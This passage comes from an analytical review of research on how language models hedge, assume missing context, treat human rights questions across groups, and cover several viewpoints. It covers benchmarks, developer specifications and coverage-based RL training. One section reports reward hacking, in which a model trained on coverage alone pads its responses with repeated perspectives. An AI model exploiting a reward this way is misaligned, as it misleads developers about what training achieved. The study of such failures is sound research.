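The models asked about the missing reference roughly a third of the time, and otherwise nearly always answered as if the question were complete. Of 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions, only 27 (5.7 percent) named an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. The researchers counted these with a text search, which may have overlooked unusual phrasings, but only a large number of misses would change the conclusion.

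This is better evidence of a poorly chosen format than the error rate is. An answer to an incomplete question counts as wrong if it doesn't match the key for the original question. "Lakota" would count as wrong in the example, although it is true of Sitting Bull. The 52 percent therefore measures how often the models failed to guess what the user had in mind. A user could spot such a failure at once if the response said which chief it was about.

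The study's best-known figure is that 75.3 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge. This figure pools both versions of the questions, and more than half of these errors were ordinary mistakes on complete questions. The share ranged from 60.8 percent for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5 percent for Nemotron 3 Super. It was 80.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B, from the previous Gemma generation, so the share can change considerably between releases.

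"Confidence" in the title is a strong word for what the raters recorded. They rated only 2.1 percent of the wrong answers as assertive and 73.2 percent as qualified, a level that includes some weak hedges. Still, most people would take a plain statement as confident.

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for unhedged ones. The models also hedged more when the reference was missing, in about 22 percent of all attempted answers compared with 14 percent for complete questions, as calculated from the published rates. But the increase was at least as large among correct guesses as among wrong ones, so it didn't help a user tell them apart. Given one wrong and one correct answer, a user who assumed the more cautiously worded one was wrong would be right 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

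The test itself may explain part of the result. The researchers instructed every model to answer "accurately and concisely", which discourages a list of possible chiefs and perhaps even a note on which one the model assumed. They also used the lowest available reasoning setting, or none.

The coding of hedges is weaker. The two raters' agreement was at first only 0.498, where 1 is perfect. They then reread the definitions, scored the wording again and agreed on all 359 responses they had both coded. This jump suggests they had settled on a simple rule, and another pair might settle on a different one.

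The raters had also labelled many requests for clarification as errors. The researchers noticed this before the analysis and recoded 247 responses with help from an AI assistant. An automatic benchmark that marks every response as right or wrong would also count these requests as errors, penalising the format that best fits an incomplete question. Sadi and colleagues connect the guessing with an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2026) that tests reward guessing when they give no credit for abstaining.

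The study also included 100 opinion questions, each in a complete and an incomplete form. Raters judged 67.8 percent of the responses to complete questions balanced, so these assistants tended to cover more than one side when a question called for it. For incomplete questions, the share was 27.0 percent. The published analysis doesn't break down the remaining responses, some of which may have been requests for clarification.

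### Hedging about human rights

The opposite error is harder to study, because it requires questions on which a second view has no place. Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, chose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. They wrote 23 questions from Articles 2 to 21, such as whether a group should have the right to seek asylum or to own property. Into each they inserted the names of 205 groups, mostly the people of a country but also 11 stateless groups such as the Kurds and the Rohingya. Each of seven models answered 4,738 prompts. (That total is 23 times 206, and the published percentages also fit 206 groups.)

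Hedging has a different meaning here. Sadi and colleagues looked for words that express uncertainty, whereas Javed and colleagues looked for an opposing view, whether the response gives it equal weight, plays it down or only alludes to it. Javed and colleagues would therefore count "Yes, although their government disputes this" as a hedge but not "I think they should", and Sadi and colleagues would do the reverse. A hedge in Javed and colleagues' sense is close to a multi-view response.

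The researchers did not count a response as hedged if it mentioned an opposing view only to refute it, or if it described how well a country protects the right in practice. They separately recorded whether a response affirmed the right and whether it contained the word "yes". They used two language models to label hedging and affirmation, and counted a response as hedged or non-affirming only if both models agreed. The table gives the share of groups for which each behaviour occurred in response to at least one of the 23 questions.

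| Model | Hedged | Did not affirm | No "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.9% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.4% | 11.1% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.4% | 24.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 5.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7.8% | 27.7% | 81.0% |

These are shares of groups, and the shares of responses are much smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 59 groups. No model hedged on more than 6 of the 23 questions for any group, so Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged in between 1.2 and 7.5 percent of its responses. The same reasoning gives well under 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The assistants therefore gave the single answer that the researchers wanted on most of these questions.

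Gemini 2.5 Pro also shows that an assistant can hedge and still commit to an answer. It hedged for more groups than any other model, yet it failed to affirm a right for only 2.4 percent of them, so it must usually have hedged by saying "yes" and then mentioning the other side. GPT-4.1 Mini seldom mentioned an opposing view but stopped short of a clear endorsement more often than Gemini did. A study that checked only for the word "yes" would have misjudged both models.

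The researchers print a pair of responses on whether people should have the right to return to their country. The response about one stateless group began with "yes" and cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the response about the people of one country called the matter complex and gave arguments for and against, including national security.

The models hedged more about some rights than others. None hedged about slavery or torture. They hedged most about taking part in elections, and most often failed to affirm the right of return. Adding "Given their history" to the question increased hedging in every model, though that wording invites a response about history and disputes.

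### Dependence on the group

If the Declaration applies to everyone, the group's name should not affect a model's response. Javed and colleagues used a chi-square test, which compares each group's number of hedged responses with the number expected if hedging were unrelated to the group. Hedging depended on the group to a statistically significant degree in four of the seven models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both Claude models). Non-affirmation depended on the group in a different set of four models.

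Some of the printed p-values don't match the test statistics beside them, and the test is unreliable when hedging is this rare. Claude Opus 4.1 hedged for about eight groups. If it hedged once for seven of them and twice for the eighth, the test statistic would be about 243, which is close to the published 240.8 and large enough to count as significant. But if nine hedges were scattered at random over 206 groups, at least two would fall on the same group about 15 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

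The evidence is much stronger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which clearly hedged more about some groups than others. Its statistic is 453, compared with about 205 expected by chance.

Javed and colleagues also conclude that a group's identity matters more than whether it is stateless or lives amid conflict. They base this on Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1 and tends to rise with the number of categories. With 206 groups, it would average about 0.21 even if identity made no difference, compared with about 0.03 for the conflict index, which has few categories. The values for identity and conflict therefore can't be compared directly. Six of the seven models scored between 0.20 and 0.24 for identity and hedging, which suggests little or no association. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, identity still has the stronger association after allowing for the number of categories.

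A question about a right also tests agreement with a norm rather than knowledge of a fact. Anyone can check whether the Declaration includes a right to return to one's country, but whether a particular group *should* have that right is a moral and political question, however broad the agreement on it. The study relies on near-universal agreement, which Sorensen and colleagues also accept as a ground for calling an answer correct. Someone who rejects that standard could defend a hedged response about elections or property. Endorsing a right without reservation for one people but debating it for another is harder to defend, unless the response identifies a relevant difference between them.

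Answers can also vary in length depending on whether users say who they are. In the same study, Sadi and colleagues asked the models 50 harmless medical questions with and without an introduction from the user. The responses averaged 188 words when the user gave no identity, 259 when the user claimed to be a patient, and 268 when the user claimed to be a physician or a researcher. Claiming expertise therefore made little difference compared with claiming to be a patient.

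### What developers ask for

Whether a response counts as a mistake also depends on what its developer wanted. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. The October 2025 edition contains rules that nobody can override, defaults that a user can change by asking, and guidelines that context can override. OpenAI explains why it needs defaults with an example about format, in which a request for code may call for an explanation or just the code. Similarly, when a user asks to debate politics, the model has to balance neutrality against helping the user explore ideas. Models could decide case by case, but their behaviour would be less predictable.

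Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, lists two defaults for contested questions. The assistant should assume an objective point of view and present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. A user can override both, for example by asking for the case for only one side. Under other rules in the list, the assistant should state its assumptions and express uncertainty. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

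The responses that Sadi and colleagues collected fall well short of the rule on assumptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the five models, asked for clarification or declined on 31.7 percent of the incomplete questions and left 80.0 percent of its wrong answers unhedged. However, the *Model Spec* covers the models behind OpenAI's products and may not fully apply to a model that others download and run. OpenAI also says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

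Anthropic relies more on the judgement of its assistant, Claude. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company hopes that Claude will understand a situation well enough to construct any rule Anthropic might have written for it, so most of the document describes considerations to weigh. Anthropic has, however, published specific aims for politics. Claude should avoid offering unsolicited political opinions and lean towards balanced information on political questions, and it should be accurate and comprehensive on any topic.

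Those aims can conflict when a political question has a factual answer. Political parties in some countries disagree about whether human activity is warming the climate, but the evidence shows that it is. What governments should do about it remains open. A response can be both accurate and balanced if it gives one answer on the cause and several on the policy. A rule that sets one format for the whole topic would get one of these parts wrong.

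The human rights questions raise the same difficulty. A model that leans towards balance on political questions may well set out both sides on the right of return. Javed and colleagues would count that as a failure, even though it would be the result the developer had asked for. But a developer that wants an even-handed assistant can hardly want it to hedge about some peoples and not others.

Anthropic tests for political even-handedness and says it worries that a model might argue more persuasively for one side or refuse to engage with some arguments. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent in the company's own evaluation. An assistant would be even-handed in this sense if it wrote an equally good one-sided essay for either party, or if it always surveyed both positions. A high score therefore doesn't show that Claude gives several views on open questions, or that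 those views are the ones people hold.

*SpecEval* (2025) describes a broader kind of audit, which checks a company's model against the company's own written rules and uses the company's model as the judge. This avoids imposing an outsider's standard, such as the view that rights questions have one answer. But the judge may share the tendencies of the model it assesses. If a model wrongly treats a question as having a reference answer, it may make the same mistake when judging the response.

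### Why finished models don't reveal the cause

Preference training could produce both errors. Raters' dislike of expressed uncertainty could teach a model to guess without saying so. Javed and colleagues suggest that hedging might be a side effect of rewarding responses that many different raters would consider harmless, though they did not test this. Both explanations are plausible, but each relies on a pressure that should reduce the other error. Preference training could therefore seem to explain almost any pattern in a finished model.

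In the human rights study, Mistral 7B Instruct hedged for more groups than four of the six commercial models did, although its developers report no RLHF. If the version that Javed and colleagues tested also had no RLHF, this kind of hedging can arise without preference training, from the base model or from SFT alone.

System prompts also affect the format. A system prompt consists of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message, so changing it requires no training. According to Fortune, Anthropic rewrote Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and require neutral terms, and trained Claude not to sway users on important political questions. Because both measures have similar aims, the 94 percent score doesn't show how much each contributed. Javed and colleagues queried models through programming interfaces, where the consumer products' system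 prompts may not have applied, so users of those products could have seen different responses.

OpenAI often changes the format of its models' answers, according to its release notes. In January 2026, the company updated a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone. In March, it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would correct errors in both directions, with fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". In May, it said an update to GPT-5.5 Instant would produce fewer responses that were too long or full of bullet points. In the notes, OpenAI credits user feedback for the March changes but doesn't say whether it made them through new example answers, preference data or a different prompt.

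Such changes can have unintended effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it. The version was supposed to improve response length, but automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

Written rules differ from the other causes because they can reach a model by several routes. OpenAI says it trains its models towards the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic says its constitution "both expresses and shapes who Claude is". A company could write example answers that follow a rule, or instruct its raters to prefer responses that do. In the second case, preference training would change the format, but the preference would be the company's rather than the raters'. A policy decision may therefore explain why an assistant surveys both sides of every political question, even if a comparison of checkpoints showed that the habit first appeared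 after DPO.

Outside researchers can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. Sadi and colleagues could repeat their test without the instruction to be concise and see whether more responses included their assumptions. They would still not know how much preference training contributed, because companies rarely release earlier checkpoints of the assistants that most people use.

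## Measuring and training coverage of several views

A response can give two sides of a question and still leave out most of the views people hold. Lake and colleagues labelled a response "both" as long as it included something from each side. To measure coverage, researchers need a list of the views people hold and a rule for deciding when a response covers one. They can then use the same rule as a reward in training and see which parts of the format change.

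### Asking people whether a response represents them

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* builds its list from a survey of 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Fifteen of its 60 questions concern policy disputes such as gun control. The other 45 come from PRISM and cover subjects like work, religion and family. The researchers picked questions that depend on values and left out those that require factual recall.

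For each of three questions, participants wrote a short opinion, then rated how well responses from eight assistants represented their own perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). They also voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

A clustering algorithm uses these votes to put people who agree and disagree with the same statements into one group, and each group counts as a viewpoint. The participants' votes therefore determine which opinions belong together, without a language model having to judge. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". For a question x with the set of viewpoints W(x), the formula is

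coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints in W(x)

A model's score is its average coverage across all questions. A weighted version weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, the votes produced six viewpoints. Suppose a response covers only the call for stricter laws, held by 61 percent, and a mixed position, held by 5 percent. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage is 0.66.

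The table gives the scores after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Policy questions | PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
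| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The average question had seven or eight viewpoints, and the average response covered about three. All eight responses together covered only 69 percent of the viewpoints. The ranking also depends on the subject. On policy questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 came last, but on the PRISM questions, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini came second to last. These assistants date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

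The scores are less certain than they look because most of the groups are small. About 60 people answered each question, and the largest group held about half of them on average, so the remaining six or seven groups had about four members each. If four people rate a response 5, 4, 4 and 4, the average is 4.25 and the viewpoint counts as covered, but if the first person gives it a 3 instead, the average falls to 3.75 and the viewpoint no longer counts as covered.

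Feeling represented is also different from being mentioned. A hypothetical response that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524, higher than seven of the eight assistants. The researchers suggest that ratings in large groups are noisier, which makes it harder for the average to reach 4. People may also not feel "mostly represented" by a response if half of it argues against their view. In that case, the measure would penalise some of the two-sided responses it is supposed to reward.

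A looser rule gives much higher numbers. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of the values behind clinical decisions, counts a value as covered if the response mentions it at all. With the values weighted by physicians' preferences, average coverage was 0.85. The difference between 0.85 and 0.39 can't be attributed to the rule alone, because the subjects and lists also differ. A coverage score means little unless the reader knows whether a mention is enough to count.

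Models that cover more views may also appear less neutral. On the policy questions, models with higher coverage tended to be the ones judged more politically slanted in an earlier study of the same questions (correlation 0.41). But the comparison includes only seven models, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about a third of the time.

Because surveys are expensive, the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's ratings from that person's written opinion and ratings of other responses. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' human and predicted scores. But they replaced one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings of the other seven, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. When all eight models are ranked by their published predictions for the policy questions, the correlation with the human ranking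 is 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first, so the predictions are a doubtful substitute for surveying people.

### Collecting views from Reddit

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collected views from about 1,200 Reddit threads on politics, economics and personal disputes in which someone asks whether they were in the wrong. Their method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones and summarises each group as a viewpoint. A language model then judges which of these viewpoints an assistant's response expresses.

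PluralEval measures coverage (recall) and precision, the share of a response's claims that match a viewpoint in the thread. It reports that coverage falls when the user reveals a belief, because the assistant leaves out opposing views. In a related test, GPT-4.1 correctly picked the more popular of two opinions about a personal dispute 77.4 percent of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2 percent when the prompt included a belief. The number of views in a response can therefore depend on the beliefs a user reveals as well as on the type of question.

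Preference training could cause this if raters like responses that agree with them. The study doesn't establish that it does, and one of its peer reviewers suggested running the test on open models before and after preference training. Another criticism in the reviews is that the coverage experiment pools several responses to the same question, so an assistant could score well by arguing for one side in one response and the other side in the next. The scores therefore mix coverage within a response with variation across responses, and a user who asks once benefits only from coverage within a response.

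The automatic matching is also lenient. In a check of 100 pairs, the language model's judgments agreed with those of human raters 80 percent of the time, and most of the errors came from counting related but different opinions as matches. Mundada and colleagues argue that this affects all models alike, so comparisons between them remain valid. That argument would fail if the leniency helped vague responses more than specific ones, since a general remark about "economic effects" is related to many opinions but expresses few of them.

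### Validity and duplicates

A weakness of coverage as a target is that a response never loses points by adding another item. Suppose a list of views on closing a city centre to cars has five entries: cleaner air, less pollution, fewer accidents, lost trade and the needs of disabled residents. The first two are the same view, so the list has only four different views. The table compares three invented responses, where each item can match at most one entry.

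| Response | Coverage, five entries | Coverage, duplicates merged | Items that are valid | Items that are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air; lost trade | 40% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Cleaner air; less pollution; lost trade | 60% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Cleaner air; lost trade; exhaust feeds the trees | 40% | 50% | 67% | 100% |

The second response scores higher than the first on the original list without adding a view, and merging the duplicates removes its advantage. The third response adds a claim that nobody on the list makes. This doesn't change its coverage on either the original or the cleaned list, so only a measure of validity detects the added claim.

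Validity matters even more for settled questions. The list for "What is the capital of Australia?" has one entry, Canberra. The responses "Canberra" and "Some people say Canberra and others say Sydney" both have 100 percent coverage, but the first has 100 percent validity and the second has 50 percent. Training a model on coverage alone would reward both responses equally.

In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) write that a diverse response can still include viewpoints the relevant population doesn't support, and that a narrow set of answers may be appropriate when people strongly agree.

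Raising coverage can also lower validity. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared many responses from people and models on tasks that included thinking of unusual uses for common objects. On this task, raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1 increased coverage, the share of human ideas that five models came close to, from 21 to 50 percent on average. Validity, the share of the models' ideas that fell within the range of human ones, dropped from 97 to 92 percent. A second group of people scored 89 and 90 percent on these measures, so some human ideas also fall outside the range. Likewise, an unmatched view on a political question may be a reasonable one that the list missed.

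### Rewarding coverage in training

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) found that prompting an assistant for several views did not reliably improve coverage and often produced rigid "On one hand" responses. Its method combines a general model with several smaller ones, each trained on text from a different community. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), Fu, Son and Bogunovic instead trained single models to cover several views without being asked.

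The researchers started with ValuePrism, a dataset of about 31,000 social situations with relevant values, rights and duties. A language model wrote these perspectives and people reviewed them, so the "human reference perspectives" are not opinions collected from people. More than half the situations had at least one redundant perspective. The researchers flagged similar pairs automatically, had a language model vote three times on whether the two perspectives in each pair meant the same thing, and removed the duplicates. They then discarded situations with only one or two perspectives left and had a model write more for those with three or four. Every remaining situation had at least five perspectives, though about 9 percent still contained a duplicate.

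Training had two stages. For SFT, the model Qwen3-14B turned the reference perspectives into 16,000 example responses, each with a list of perspectives followed by a summary in ordinary prose. The second stage used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, on 12,000 situations. The reward was approximately

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × distinctness + format

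Here coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the response matches, and distinctness is the share of its listed perspectives that remain after merging near-duplicates. In practice, the first two terms rise in steps up to these limits. The format term adds at most 0.2 for following the two-part layout, using a fixed sentence pattern, and naming the listed perspectives again in the summary.

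A separate network scores the similarity between each listed perspective and each reference. A pair counts only if each is the other's best match and the score passes a threshold. The program then removes both from further matching. A response therefore can't use one general sentence to earn credit for several references, or several sentences to earn repeated credit for the same reference. With five references, each new match adds about 0.3. One duplicate in a list of five lowers the distinctness part by about 0.06, and near-duplicate lines also incur a 0.2 penalty, which can cancel the entire format reward.

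The reward does not penalize a listed perspective that matches nothing. If that perspective differs from the others listed, coverage and distinctness both stay the same. In the car example, the remark about exhaust and trees would not lower the model's reward.

The main test used 2,000 more situations from the same dataset. A classifier estimated how strongly each response implied each reference perspective, on a scale from 0 to 100.

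| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for several views | Ordinary prompt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |

GPT-5.4 and a version of the system from *Modular Pluralism* both scored 39.2 when asked for several views. All four small models did better after training. Their responses were shorter than those of the prompted models, so they did not gain coverage by writing more.

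The comparison favours the trained models because they were trained on the same kind of situation, with references written in the same pattern. Gains were smaller on an adapted version of the automated benchmark from *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. Compared with prompting for several views, training raised Qwen2.5 3B's score by 72 percent on the main test but by only 10 percent on this benchmark, from 0.326 to 0.359. Qwen3 8B improved from 0.337 to 0.428, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 with the prompt alone. A language model judged all these responses, so the scores can't be compared with those from the human survey, and the doubts about automatic judging apply to them too.

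### What the reward and the examples each taught

The two-part layout came from the SFT examples, which Qwen3-14B wrote in a structure the researchers specified. The format reward, which made up at most a tenth of the total reward, then helped keep that layout in place. Coverage kept rising during reinforcement learning in both the lists and the prose summaries, while the summaries stayed about the same length. This is good evidence that the reward improved coverage beyond what the model had learned from the examples.

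It is less clear how much each stage contributed. The main results compare prompted models with fully trained ones. A model trained with SFT alone would show how much of the coverage came from the SFT examples. Those examples were written from the reference perspectives, so the model learned from them to give several views as well as how to lay them out.

Comparing different rewards gives clearer evidence because everything else stayed the same. The next table shows Qwen2.5 3B's results on situations with five reference perspectives.

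| Weight of coverage to distinctness | Coverage score | Distinct perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 53.9 | 91.4% |
| 5 to 1 (chosen) | 54.6 | 97.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 48.8 | 98.5% |
| 1 to 1 | 43.7 | 99.0% |

Without the reward for distinctness, responses kept getting longer after the first 20 training steps; with it, their length levelled off. The extra length did not improve coverage on the test (53.9, against 54.6 with the reward), and more of the perspectives were repetitions. Fu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model exploits how the reward is calculated. The experiment reproduces the problem with the second response about cars. Giving distinctness more weight did not solve it, because the model then covered fewer of the references.

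The matching rule had an even larger effect. When the researchers let several listed perspectives match the same reference, the coverage score fell from 54.6 to 39.4. It fell to 42.0 when they kept the strict matching but used a similarity network that had not been trained for the task. A developer who wants coverage therefore has to specify precisely what counts as a view, because a crude approximation trains the model to do something else.

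These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model give more views on open questions, but not that ordinary preference training has done so in released assistants. Although Fu and colleagues describe their method as a form of RLHF, its reward counts matches between a response and a list, and nobody chooses the better of two responses. A reward model trained on such choices would teach a model to cover several views only if raters preferred responses that did, and the evidence on whether they do is mostly indirect.

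### The cost on settled questions

None of the three benchmarks that Fu and colleagues used consists of settled questions. GPT-5.4 rated the trained models' responses for factuality, among other qualities, but on the same social situations, which have at least five perspectives each. A good rating on these is weak evidence that the model would still answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital.

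There is reason to expect the model to offer several views even on settled questions. Every training situation called for five or more perspectives, so the model never saw a case in which one answer was enough. Unmatched items carried no penalty, so training never discouraged it from adding a doubtful alternative either. The model might still recognise a factual question from what it learned earlier, and the KL penalty discourages large changes, but any success on settled questions would then come from its earlier training.

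Developers could test this with little effort by adding questions with a single reference answer to the training data and subtracting reward for items that match no reference answer. A survey of opinions would then receive less reward than a single answer on those questions. This would teach the model when to stop adding items, but it wouldn't supply missing knowledge, just as the reward for agreement that Jain and colleagues tried wouldn't.

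### Training for variation across samples

Other interventions are meant to vary a model's responses to a repeated question. In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen and colleagues fine-tune models on a large collection of tasks with many valid answers, including survey responses and random numbers, so that over many samples a model covers the valid answers in suitable proportions. They report that their method often does better than both base models and ordinary assistants on datasets held out of training.

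They also found that ordinary post-training helps models use knowledge they already have but makes them worse at adapting to a new distribution of answers described in the prompt. This suggests that the best training for settled questions may differ from the best training for questions with varied answers. A developer could include both kinds of task in training, so the finding doesn't show that a model must lose accuracy to gain variety.

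*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also study the range of answers across samples. The second includes the opposite fault, over-dispersion, in which answers vary too much. It finds that SFT, which trains a model on example answers, can either narrow or widen the range of its responses, which fits the evidence from Olmo 3.

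None of this necessarily increases the number of views in a response, and someone who asks once may still read only one side. Fu and colleagues' method, by contrast, measures distinctness only within a response, so a model could earn the full reward by giving everyone the same list. A developer who wants several views in each response and variation across responses has to reward both.

### The objection from false balance

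A response that includes every view can make weak positions look as respectable as strong ones. If an assistant lists five positions on whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, readers may conclude that experts disagree. Unweighted coverage encourages this, because a position held by 5 percent of people counts as much as one held by 61 percent.

Defenders of Overton pluralism can reply that, under the definition from Sorensen and colleagues, a model has to cover the reasonable answers and no others. A settled question has only one reasonable answer, so the correct response is to give that answer alone.

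The reply works if someone removes the indefensible answers before scoring, but current methods do little of this. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* lists a view because a group of participants holds it, however weak the evidence. Its questions are about values, which avoids most of the difficulty. Mundada and colleagues take their views from Reddit, so a popular mistake about economics could become a view that assistants are expected to cover. One reviewer also noted that Reddit users are disproportionately male. ValuePrism's reviewers provide some check, but they judged perspectives that a language model had proposed.

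Weighting views by popularity is only a partial remedy, because it reduces the reward for including a rare mistake but increases the reward for including a common one. For questions with a factual part, the weight would also have to reflect the evidence.

A response can also mislead by treating all defensible views alike. Several positions on whether moderate coffee drinking lengthens life are reasonable, but some have better studies behind them. An honest response would say which, and how certain the evidence is. Fu and colleagues write that a pluralistic response should indicate trade-offs and uncertainties, but their reward measures neither, so a model can earn the full reward by listing five matching positions without mentioning the evidence.
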